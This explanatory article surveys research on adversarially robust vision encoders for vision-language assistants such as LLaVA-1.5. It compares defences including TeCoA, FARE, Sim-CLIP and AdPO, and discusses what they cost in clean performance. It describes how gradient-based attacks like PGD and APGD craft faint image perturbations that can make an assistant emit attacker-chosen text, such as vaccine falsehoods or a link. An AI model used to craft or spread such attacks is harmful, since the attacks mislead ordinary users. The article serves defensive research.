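# What adversarially robust vision encoders cost a vision-language assistant

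## How an assistant uses its vision encoder, and what makes an encoder robust

A vision-language assistant takes a picture and a written request, such as "How many people are in this room?", and answers in text. Most open assistants join two existing networks. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a large language model produces the answer from those numbers and the request. The usual encoder is the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

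Anyone who has this encoder's weights can compute an adversarial perturbation, a change to a picture that is too faint for most people to notice but makes the assistant describe things that are not there or repeat a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the encoder on perturbed pictures to produce a robust encoder. An assistant that uses a robust encoder resists attacks far better but often does worse on ordinary pictures. Some researchers hold that careful fine-tuning keeps the loss in performance small, some that adversarial training on web-scale data removes it, and others that part of it is unavoidable.

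### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its smaller version uses a small network called the projector to connect a CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, to Vicuna-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters.

The software crops a photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (the "14" in its name), which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It then passes them through 24 layers, in which each patch's vector takes in information from the others. The output is one vector per patch, each 1,024 numbers long according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The encoder also computes an extra vector, the class token, which summarizes the whole image. CLIP classifies images with the class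 token, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which come from the encoder's second-to-last layer according to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024).

The projector, a two-layer network, converts each of the 576 patch vectors into a visual token, a vector of the size that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna processes the visual tokens and the vectors for the words of the request as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

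The position of a visual token matters. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) took 4,318 photographs that each contained one small target object and replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token. Replacing only the tokens at the object's location, about 13 of the 576, removed a third of the previously named objects from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well, about 33 in all, removed 72%. Replacing a comparable number of tokens elsewhere had less effect. A replacement encoder therefore has to keep several hundred local vectors usable, which is a stricter requirement than producing one good summary of the image.

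OpenFlamingo, the other assistant common in this research, uses the same CLIP encoder but connects it differently. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues built it as an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo (*OpenFlamingo*, 2023). A module called a Perceiver resampler first condenses the patch vectors into a fixed number of tokens, whatever the size of the input (*Flamingo*, 2022). These tokens never join the text sequence. In the nine-billion-parameter version, every fourth layer of the language model has an added cross-attention module, which computes a weighted mixture of the image tokens for each word position and adds it to that position's vector.

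### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors, or embeddings, in the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching images and texts and lowered it for all mismatched combinations. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

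CLIP can then sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category, usually "A photo of a" followed by the category's name. The text encoder embeds the sentences, and the image encoder embeds the picture. CLIP picks the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. To obtain probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one. The table shows an invented example with three categories and a factor of 100, before and after an attack on a photograph of a dog.

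| Sentence | Similarity, clean image | Probability | Similarity, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.24 | 11.9% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.26 | 88.1% |
| A photo of a truck. | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.03% |

Shifts of 0.02 and 0.03 in two similarities reverse the result. The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the "photo" sentence instead of the category name alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples.

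Zero-shot accuracy depends only on the direction of one summary vector. An assistant uses hundreds of patch vectors, and the projector responds to their lengths as well as their directions. A robust encoder can therefore classify well and still work poorly in an assistant.

### Perturbation budgets and the attacks that use them

Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Attack studies limit how far any of these values may move, and call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. Formally, ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, z is the altered one, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. At a budget of 4/255, a pixel with the values (200, 120, 64) can become anything from (196, 116, 60) to (204, 124, 68). The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may alter all 338,688 values of a 336×336 image at once. Schlarmann and colleagues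 describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and say that a user who pays close attention could notice changes of 4/255.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the image that makes the model fail worst. "Worst" needs a number, the loss. For a classifier the loss is high when the correct category gets a low probability. For an assistant it is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the correct caption or answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss in small steps:

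1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

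In one formula, with step size α and Π for the projection,

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L(z_t))\big).$$

Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step is 1/255. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value rises by 1 each step until it reaches 124, where the projection holds it. If the gradient changes sign, the value comes down again.

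PGD works poorly if the step size is badly chosen, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the budget, so that early iterations search widely, and it carries over part of each previous move into the next. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step and returns to the best image found so far if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stalled. The smaller steps let later iterations refine that image.

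A score under attack still depends on how the attacker runs APGD. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares a single run of 100 iterations that attacks one reference answer with a staged version called APGD-Ensemble. The staged version attacks several reference answers in turn, sets aside the images on which the model has already failed, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. For LLaVA with the standard encoder at 8/255, average accuracy on questions was 12.5% under the single run and 0% under the ensemble, so scores under the two attacks are not comparable.

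### The two scores: CIDEr and VQA accuracy

Studies grade captions with CIDEr, a measure from 2015 that compares the machine's caption with several that people wrote for the same picture. It breaks each caption into its single words and its runs of two, three and four words. Each run gets a weight, which is high if the run recurs in the caption and low if it is common across the whole dataset, so that "fire engine" weighs much more than "on the". CIDEr then takes the cosine similarity between the weights of the machine's caption c and those of each human caption r in the reference set R, and averages:

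$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c,R) = \frac{10}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(r)\big).$$

Here g_n(c) is the list of weights for runs of n words. The commonly used version adds a penalty for captions of the wrong length, and papers report the result multiplied by 100.

CIDEr therefore has a maximum of 1,000 and is not a percentage. A good score on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, is somewhat above 100. A drop of 10 points from 115 means the captions share about 9% less weighted wording with the human ones. Vaguer nouns can cause such a drop as easily as outright errors. The weights also depend on the dataset, so a 10-point drop on COCO isn't directly comparable to a 10-point drop on Flickr30k, another caption set.

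VQA (visual question answering) accuracy is a score for short answers. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in the picture. Both have ten human answers per question. An answer earns full credit if at least four of the ten people gave it, and 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 if three, two or one did. The match must be exact apart from trivial formatting, so "couch" can score zero if everyone wrote "sofa". A one-point difference is roughly one question in a hundred. Many robustness studies test on only 500 images, where chance alone moves an accuracy near 50% by about two points either way.

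Comparing results across papers requires more caution than comparing results within one. For LLaVA-1.5 7B with the standard encoder and no attack, Schlarmann and colleagues report 115.5 on COCO and 37.1 on TextVQA, while Malik and colleagues report 121.3 and 42.9. These gaps of almost six points come from differences in set-up, such as the number of test images and the training run that produced the assistant.

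### What an attack does to the standard encoder

In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, an attack at 2/255 cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 115.5 to 4.0 on COCO and from 74.5 to 2.9 on VQAv2. They also ran targeted attacks, which try to make the model produce an exact output. They tried six sentences, including false claims about vaccines and a link to visit, on 25 images each, and all 150 attempts succeeded with the standard encoder. Someone could post such images on the web to target ordinary users who ask an assistant about them.

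An attacker does not need access to the assistant being attacked. When Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations of 4/255 against OpenFlamingo and showed the perturbed images to LLaVA, LLaVA's COCO score dropped to 25.5. The two assistants have different language models and connecting parts but share the CLIP encoder, which makes the encoder the natural place for a defence.

### Adversarial training

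The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\phi; z, y_i).$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version $z$ of each training image $x_i$ that gives the highest loss within the budget. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the encoder's weights φ to lower the loss on those worst versions. The $y_i$ are the training targets. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it. Schlarmann and colleagues use ten steps of 1/255, so each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

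The methods differ in their loss L. TeCoA trains the encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet images correctly, while FARE trains it to keep their embeddings close to the original CLIP's embeddings of the clean images. Training with a larger ε makes the encoder more robust but generally lowers its performance on clean images further.

Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the projected features of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. With the standard encoder, it was about 0.53. With an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale data, in an assistant that they then also trained on attacked images, it was about 0.95. The language model in the second assistant therefore receives nearly the same input whether the image is clean or attacked.

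### Swapping the encoder or retraining the assistant

There are two ways to install a robust encoder. In a plug-in swap, the developer replaces the old encoder and leaves the projector and the language model unchanged. This takes no work beyond making the new encoder, but it succeeds only if the new vectors have the same format and nearly the same meaning as CLIP's, because the projector was trained only on CLIP's vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE for this case and count it as an advantage that the assistant needs no further training.

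The alternative is to rebuild the assistant around the new encoder by repeating LLaVA's two training stages. In the first, the projector learns from image-caption pairs to convert the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. In the second, called instruction tuning, the projector and the language model learn to follow requests about images. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 pairs in the first stage and 665,000 examples in the second. They report that the stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or some 200 processor-hours in total. That is modest by industry standards, though a larger assistant would need far more. A developer can also perturb the images during the second stage, which is called adversarial instruction tuning.

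Malik and colleagues argue that the swap limits robustness, because an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's embeddings will share many of CLIP's weaknesses. After a swap, an assistant's clean score may fall because the robust encoder has discarded information, or because the old projector does not correctly map vectors that still contain it. Retraining can fix only the second problem.

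## The view that careful fine-tuning keeps the cost small

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute most of the loss in clean performance to a poor choice of fine-tuning objective. When they replaced LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder with TeCoA², its average clean score over four tasks fell from 76.2 to 61.6. With FARE², trained on the same images with the same settings, the average was 71.1, so the new objective recovered about two thirds of the loss. With larger training perturbations (4/255), it recovered a little under half (65.0, against 55.2 for TeCoA⁴). These averages are only a rough summary because they mix CIDEr scores with accuracies.

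### TeCoA's loss and its two faults

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2023. It turns CLIP into a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and then applies adversarial training to that classifier. The text encoder stays fixed and supplies one embedding ψ(t_k) for the sentence that names each category k. For an image x of category y, with image embedding φ(x), the loss is

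$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(y,x) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct category. The formula omits the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. For the dog photograph in the previous section, the attack lowers the probability of "dog" from 95.2% to 11.9%, which raises the loss from 0.05 to 2.13.

Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in this loss. One is that it fits the encoder only to ImageNet's class names. The encoder can lower the loss by rearranging its embeddings as long as those 1,000 categories stay apart, even if this merges things that ImageNet has no names for, such as two variants of an airliner. In their tests, TeCoA² gained accuracy on ImageNet but lost an average of 13 points across 13 other datasets.

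The other fault is that cosine similarity ignores length. If fine-tuning doubled every number in one image's embedding and halved every number in another's, the TeCoA loss would not change, but an assistant's projector would receive quite different inputs. Schlarmann and colleagues think retraining the projector could repair this second fault, but they see no easy remedy for the first.

### FARE's loss

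FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, starts from what a plug-in swap requires. On a clean image the new encoder should produce what the original CLIP encoder, φ_Org, produces. On any perturbed copy z within the budget, it should produce that same vector. The unperturbed image is itself one of the allowed copies, so a single worst-case distance covers both requirements:

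$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

If this loss is small, the clean embedding must also be close to CLIP's, because the distance at z = x cannot exceed the maximum. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would match CLIP on every clean training image, and no attack within the budget would change its embeddings of those images.

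FARE's loss needs no labels, captions or text encoder because the training target for each image is the vector that the frozen original encoder computes from it. Any collection of images would therefore do, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet so that they could compare FARE with TeCoA on equal terms. The squared distance in the loss, unlike cosine similarity, also takes the vectors' lengths into account.

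They then measured how far each encoder's embeddings lay from CLIP's clean embeddings on 500 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the mean squared distance, first on clean images and then under an attack at 4/255 that tried to maximize it.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
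| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but even on clean images they are far from the CLIP embeddings that the projector was trained on. FARE's embeddings stay much closer to CLIP's, though even FARE²'s differ from them on clean images. The choice of distance measure seems to matter little. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences on a smaller encoder, clean accuracy on other datasets stayed at 48.6%.

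### Theorem 3.1: from distance to similarity

FARE's loss contains no text, yet zero-shot classification compares images with sentences. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two in their Theorem 3.1. For any image x and text t, with φ_FT for the fine-tuned encoder,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2 .$$

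The proof uses the fact that a cosine is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. The text vector is the same in both cosines, so the cosine cannot change by more than the distance between the two scaled image vectors. The scaled vectors differ because the original image vectors differ and because they are divided by different lengths. The difference between two vectors' lengths is never greater than the distance between the vectors, so each of these effects contributes at most the distance between the original image vectors divided by the length of one of them. Adding the two contributions gives the factor of 2.

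In an invented example where embeddings have only two numbers, the original encoder gives (6, 8), which has length 10, and the fine-tuned encoder gives (7, 8), which has length 10.63. The distance between them is 1, so by the theorem any similarity can change by at most 2/10.63, or about 0.19. For a sentence embedding of (1, 0), the similarity rises from 0.600 to 0.659, a change of about 0.06.

The bound is loose for practical purposes. In the dog example, "dog" led "cat" by 0.03, so the order is guaranteed to survive only if each similarity moves by less than 0.015. The theorem guarantees that only when the distance is below 0.75% of the embedding's length. FARE²'s typical drift on clean images is about 5.7, the square root of 32.7, so embeddings would have to be about 760 units long for the guarantee to apply. The theorem gives a reason to train for a small distance, but we have to measure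 accuracy to know whether the distance is small enough.

The same algebra works if the fine-tuned encoder processes a perturbed image z instead of x, because the proof assumes nothing about where the two image vectors come from. FARE's loss therefore also limits how much an attack can change a similarity.

### The recipe and its price

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with two passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. They used batches of 128 images at 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than the 336 by 336 that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rose to 0.00001 and then decayed.

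They estimate that the fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. A rough count gives a similar figure. Two passes over 1.28 million images, with ten gradient computations per image for the attack and one for the update, come to about 28 million gradient computations. CLIP's training took about 12.8 billion, from 32 epochs over 400 million images.

Careful fine-tuning partly means choosing these settings well. On a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times higher raised FARE⁴'s robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate to preserve clean accuracy. The original ViT-B/32 scored 64.1% on those datasets, so training with a budget of 4/255 lowered the small encoder's clean accuracy by more than 15 points at either rate.

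They also checked whether their settings had put TeCoA at a disadvantage, again on ViT-B/32 but with a training budget of only 1/255. Mao and colleagues' published TeCoA encoder averaged 50.3% on clean images from the other datasets, 13.8 points below the original CLIP. TeCoA with the new settings reached 53.1%, and FARE reached 60.5%. The new settings therefore recovered 2.8 points and the new objective another 7.4, leaving FARE 3.6 points below the original CLIP. This is the best evidence for their view, because it separates the effect of the settings from that of the objective.

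### What the loss constrains and what LLaVA reads

FARE's loss applies only to the class token, although LLaVA reads the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues report this mismatch in their appendix. In early experiments, they included all the tokens in the loss, but this took more memory and computation and brought no improvement.

Training on the class token still constrains the patch vectors somewhat, because the encoder's last layer computes the class token partly from the previous layer's patch vectors, which are the ones LLaVA uses. But the class token is a weighted mixture, and many different sets of patch vectors can give the same mixture. The vectors for a region that contributes little to it, perhaps a line of small print in a corner, could change a good deal without raising the loss.

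The mismatch also weakens the complaint about how TeCoA handles embedding length. That complaint concerns the summary embedding, which LLaVA never receives, so it applies to an assistant only if the patch vectors drift in length too. Neither the theorem nor the table of distances covers the patch vectors. The assistant's scores after the encoder is swapped are the only direct evidence that FARE preserves those vectors well enough.

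### Sim-CLIP and SLADE: direction without length

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept FARE's label-free approach but went back to cosine similarity. Their encoder processes a clean image and one perturbed copy of it, and training raises the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors, R_c and R_p:

$$L=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{stopgrad}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{stopgrad}(R_p)\big)\Big].$$

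An encoder could minimize a plain similarity loss by giving every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse. The stop-gradient operation is meant to prevent this by treating one vector in each half of the formula as a constant, so that training moves only the other. The rest of the training setup follows FARE's, with ten attack steps and two epochs on ImageNet, but uses batches of 64.

Both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so the loss never compares it with the original CLIP. Only the starting weights and the short, gentle training keep the encoder close to the original. The loss also ignores the vectors' length, as TeCoA's does, which Schlarmann and colleagues criticized. By their reasoning, Sim-CLIP should do badly as a plug-in replacement for the original CLIP, but Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA-1.5 scored 125.6 on clean COCO images with Sim-CLIP² and 121.9 with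 the original CLIP.

That result is hard to trust. In the same table, FARE² also beats the original CLIP on COCO, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues measured a loss of 5.6 points. The undefended assistant scores 21.8 under attack at 2/255, compared with 4.0 in the earlier study, which suggests that Sim-CLIP used a weaker attack. The table's three OKVQA scores for OpenFlamingo with the original encoder (48.5 clean, 1.8 at 2/255 and 0.0 at 4/255) are identical to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published for a different dataset, VQAv2. Sim-CLIP therefore does not settle whether length matters.

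Hossain and Imteaj also object that FARE's squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning, but FARE measures distance between embeddings, not pixels. They argue too that distances become hard to tell apart in spaces with many dimensions. This is a real concern in general, but FARE only compares an image with its own target.

In *SLADE* (2025), Hossain and Imteaj extended their work to cover jailbreaks, attacks that get an assistant to comply with harmful requests. They aim to keep the fine-grained detail that they think earlier defences lose. SLADE keeps the stop-gradient and adds a weighting parameter λ, which they tuned by its effect on caption scores.

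### AdPO: training through the language model

FARE and Sim-CLIP train the encoder without a language model, assuming that good embeddings will lead to good answers. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model into the training loop. It adapts preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

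Running LLaVA-1.5 itself in the loop would have been expensive. They built a small assistant instead, from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and a language model with 450 million parameters, and updated only the encoder. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Perturb the image x with FARE's attack, which pushes its embedding as far as possible from CLIP's clean embedding. The result is x_adv.
2. Ask the assistant "What is the content of the image?" about both versions. The answer to the clean image, y_w, becomes the preferred answer, and the answer to the attacked image, y_l, becomes the rejected one.
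3. Update the encoder to lower a preference loss L_P plus λ times a second loss L_A, with λ = 1.

The two losses are

$$L_P=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{adv})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{adv})}\Big),\qquad L_A=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{adv}).$$

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to image x during training, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss L_P is 0.69, because σ(0) is 0.5. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, L_P falls to 0.63.

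L_P directly rewards the right answer on clean images, whereas FARE protects clean images only as one case among the perturbed ones. On attacked images, L_P only discourages the wrong answer, while L_A rewards the right one. In the ICLR conference version, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) replaced this plain form of L_A with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning because they expected the plain form to overfit.

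The preprint gives these clean scores for LLaVA-1.5 7B after a plug-in swap:

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| AdPO² | 114.3 | 73.8 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
| AdPO⁴ | 109.2 | 65.7 | 30.0 | 70.0 |

The two AdPO encoders average 73.1 and 68.7, against 71.1 and 65.0 for the two FARE encoders, so AdPO recovers a little over a third of what FARE loses. At the smaller budget, nearly all of the gain is in captions, and AdPO² beats FARE² by only 0.3 points on TextVQA and 0.2 on VQAv2. This fits the training, in which the assistant only describes pictures. In OpenFlamingo, the AdPO² encoder comes within 1.3 points of the original encoder on all four tasks, although OpenFlamingo connects its encoder to the language model quite differently from the small assistant used in training.

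Liu, Gui and colleagues write that they evaluated on 500 randomly selected images, but their clean scores for CLIP and FARE match to the decimal those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who used every available test image. If the AdPO scores come from 500 images and the baselines from the full sets, gaps of a few tenths are meaningless and even a gap of two or three points is uncertain. Liu, Gui and colleagues also contradict themselves about λ, writing in their description of the method that larger values improve robustness and in their experiments section that larger values improve clean performance.

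### Captions in place of class names

Two other methods keep FARE's loss and add text descriptions richer than TeCoA's class names. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet training image in about 50 words. Their loss is FARE's squared distance plus ten times CLIP's original contrastive loss, which is low when the perturbed image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The attack is designed to raise this sum, so it pushes the image away from both its caption and its clean embedding.

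They based this on a measurement of 10,000 ImageNet images. Clean images had an average similarity of 0.285 to their class sentences and 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack cut the class-sentence similarity to 0.120 but the caption similarity only to 0.203, which means that much of the picture's content survived the attack and the encoder was never trained to protect it. FARE's attack cut the caption similarity to 0.157, and the combined attack cut it to 0.091.

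They fine-tuned at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested zero-shot classification at the same budget with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets for a mid-sized encoder, ViT-B/16, and over 12 datasets for ViT-L/14, the encoder that assistants use.

| Method | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, attacked |
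|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 25.5% |
| Caption-guided | 51.6% | 25.8% | 57.2% | 24.7% |

On ViT-B/16, the captions improve robustness by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Replacing them with class names gave 49.7% accuracy on clean images and 23.3% on attacked images, so the detail in the text seems to help. On ViT-L/14, the captions improve clean accuracy but slightly reduce robustness.

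Much of the ViT-L/14 result comes from one dataset, PCAM, which contains medical images in two classes. FARE scores exactly 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which is what an encoder would score if it gave every image the same label. Without PCAM, the caption-guided encoder leads FARE by 1.7 points on clean images and by 0.8 under attack. Waseda and colleagues list no scores for the original CLIP beside these, so their tables show an improvement over FARE but not how much accuracy is still lost compared with CLIP. Their main experiments do not include an assistant.

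*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two components in a method called DAFT. The visual component is FARE's squared distance to the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean image. The semantic component pulls the perturbed image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other caption in the batch that is most similar to the image, whereas Waseda and colleagues compare each image with all the captions in the batch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first adversarial training to use descriptive captions, but the 2025 caption-guided method came earlier.

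They test DAFT as a plug-in replacement in LLaVA-1.5, which Waseda and colleagues did not do in their main experiments. They report better robustness than earlier methods at 2/255 on zero-shot classification, captioning and question answering. In their abstract and list of contributions, they claim only gains in robustness, so DAFT is weak support for the view that fine-tuning can keep the loss in clean performance small.

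Work on the text side has continued this year. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes its training attacks from enriched text embeddings, so that the perturbations do not depend on small changes of wording, and reports a better balance between clean and robust zero-shot accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a stand-in classification dataset weakens the encoder because it departs too far from how CLIP originally learned.

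### Whether staying close to CLIP limits robustness

The main objection to FARE is that keeping embeddings close to CLIP's is the wrong goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that methods of this kind "focus narrowly on minimizing the feature discrepancies between clean and adversarial examples" and so fail against attacks that target the match between image and text. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, call such fine-tuning "lightweight" and train a robust encoder from scratch instead. Malik and colleagues expect an encoder that stays near CLIP to share many of its weaknesses (see the previous section).

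FARE's trade-off comes from its target, the original CLIP's embeddings, rather than from the formula for its loss, since an encoder with zero loss would be both faithful and robust. The original CLIP's embedding can move by about 30 units (the square root of 903.8) under an attack at 4/255, which means that CLIP relies partly on details so faint that such an attack can erase or forge them. An encoder needs those details to reproduce CLIP's output on clean images but has to ignore them to resist the attack, so FARE ends up with a compromise. An encoder that didn't have to match CLIP's embeddings could base its output on sturdier features, but an assistant's existing projector would not be able to use them.

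The scores are consistent with a limit of this kind. With AdPO⁴, the strongest plug-in encoder in the preprint's comparison, LLaVA-1.5 scores 47.8 on COCO under attack at 4/255. That is higher than the 40.9 it scores with FARE⁴, but well under half the original encoder's clean score of 115.5. These scores do not prove that closeness to CLIP is the cause. AdPO's loss has no term for the distance to CLIP's embeddings, though its encoder must still work with a projector trained on them. Testing whether closeness to CLIP is the cause would require retraining the projector around a robust encoder, which these studies do not do.

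There is also some evidence that robust encoders lose more performance than standard clean benchmarks show. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on images with difficult natural variation but no adversarial perturbations, and found that robust CLIP did worse than the original CLIP in most cases.

The practical reply to the objection is that FARE requires a single fine-tuning run, and the resulting encoder works in any assistant built on the same CLIP model. Schlarmann and colleagues used the same FARE encoders in OpenFlamingo and in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 without changing anything else. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, FARE² lowered scores by 7.2 points on COCO and 2.9 on VQAv2. Retraining has to be repeated for every assistant, and it is impossible without the original training data.

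This advantage depends on the assistant keeping CLIP's weights frozen, as LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo do. Some newer assistants train the encoder along with everything else, so a robust version of the original CLIP would not fit them. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after such an assistant is trained, with little extra effort, but they did not test this.

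## The view that large-scale robust pretraining removes the cost

Some researchers think they can avoid FARE's compromise by training a new encoder instead of fine-tuning CLIP. They train it on attacked images from the start, using more than a billion pictures from the web, and then build the assistant around it. Wang, Xie and colleagues say their models achieve robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) and a June 2026 study by Malik, Naseer and Khan reach a similar position by putting encoders that others had trained into LLaVA.

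### The case against short fine-tuning

Wang, Xie and colleagues mainly object that TeCoA and FARE are fine-tuned only on ImageNet. They found that TeCoA⁴ nearly matched the original CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures (74.9% against 75.5%) but had less than half its accuracy at telling car models apart (37.8% against 77.9%). They hypothesize that the fine-tuned encoders severely overfit to ImageNet because its pictures lack diversity.

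Malik, Shamshad and colleagues argue that FARE trains too briefly to bring more than modest robustness. It makes only two passes through ImageNet, which they read as a deliberate limit to protect what CLIP already knows. They add that an encoder may resist perturbations and still represent images less well, and that the language model has no chance to adapt to those representations when the new encoder is swapped in.

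The overfitting hypothesis is plausible, but Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test it in isolation. They compared a short fine-tuning run on ImageNet with a long training run on web data, and the two runs also differed in loss and starting point. A direct test would run FARE on web images with everything else unchanged, which is possible because its loss needs no labels.

### AdvXL: making adversarial training affordable at scale

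Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, so until recently researchers mostly applied it to small models and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed with a method called AdvXL, which spends most of the training on small images and weak attacks, then finishes with a short stage on full-size images and stronger attacks. Two of these researchers, Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie, later worked on ΔCLIP.

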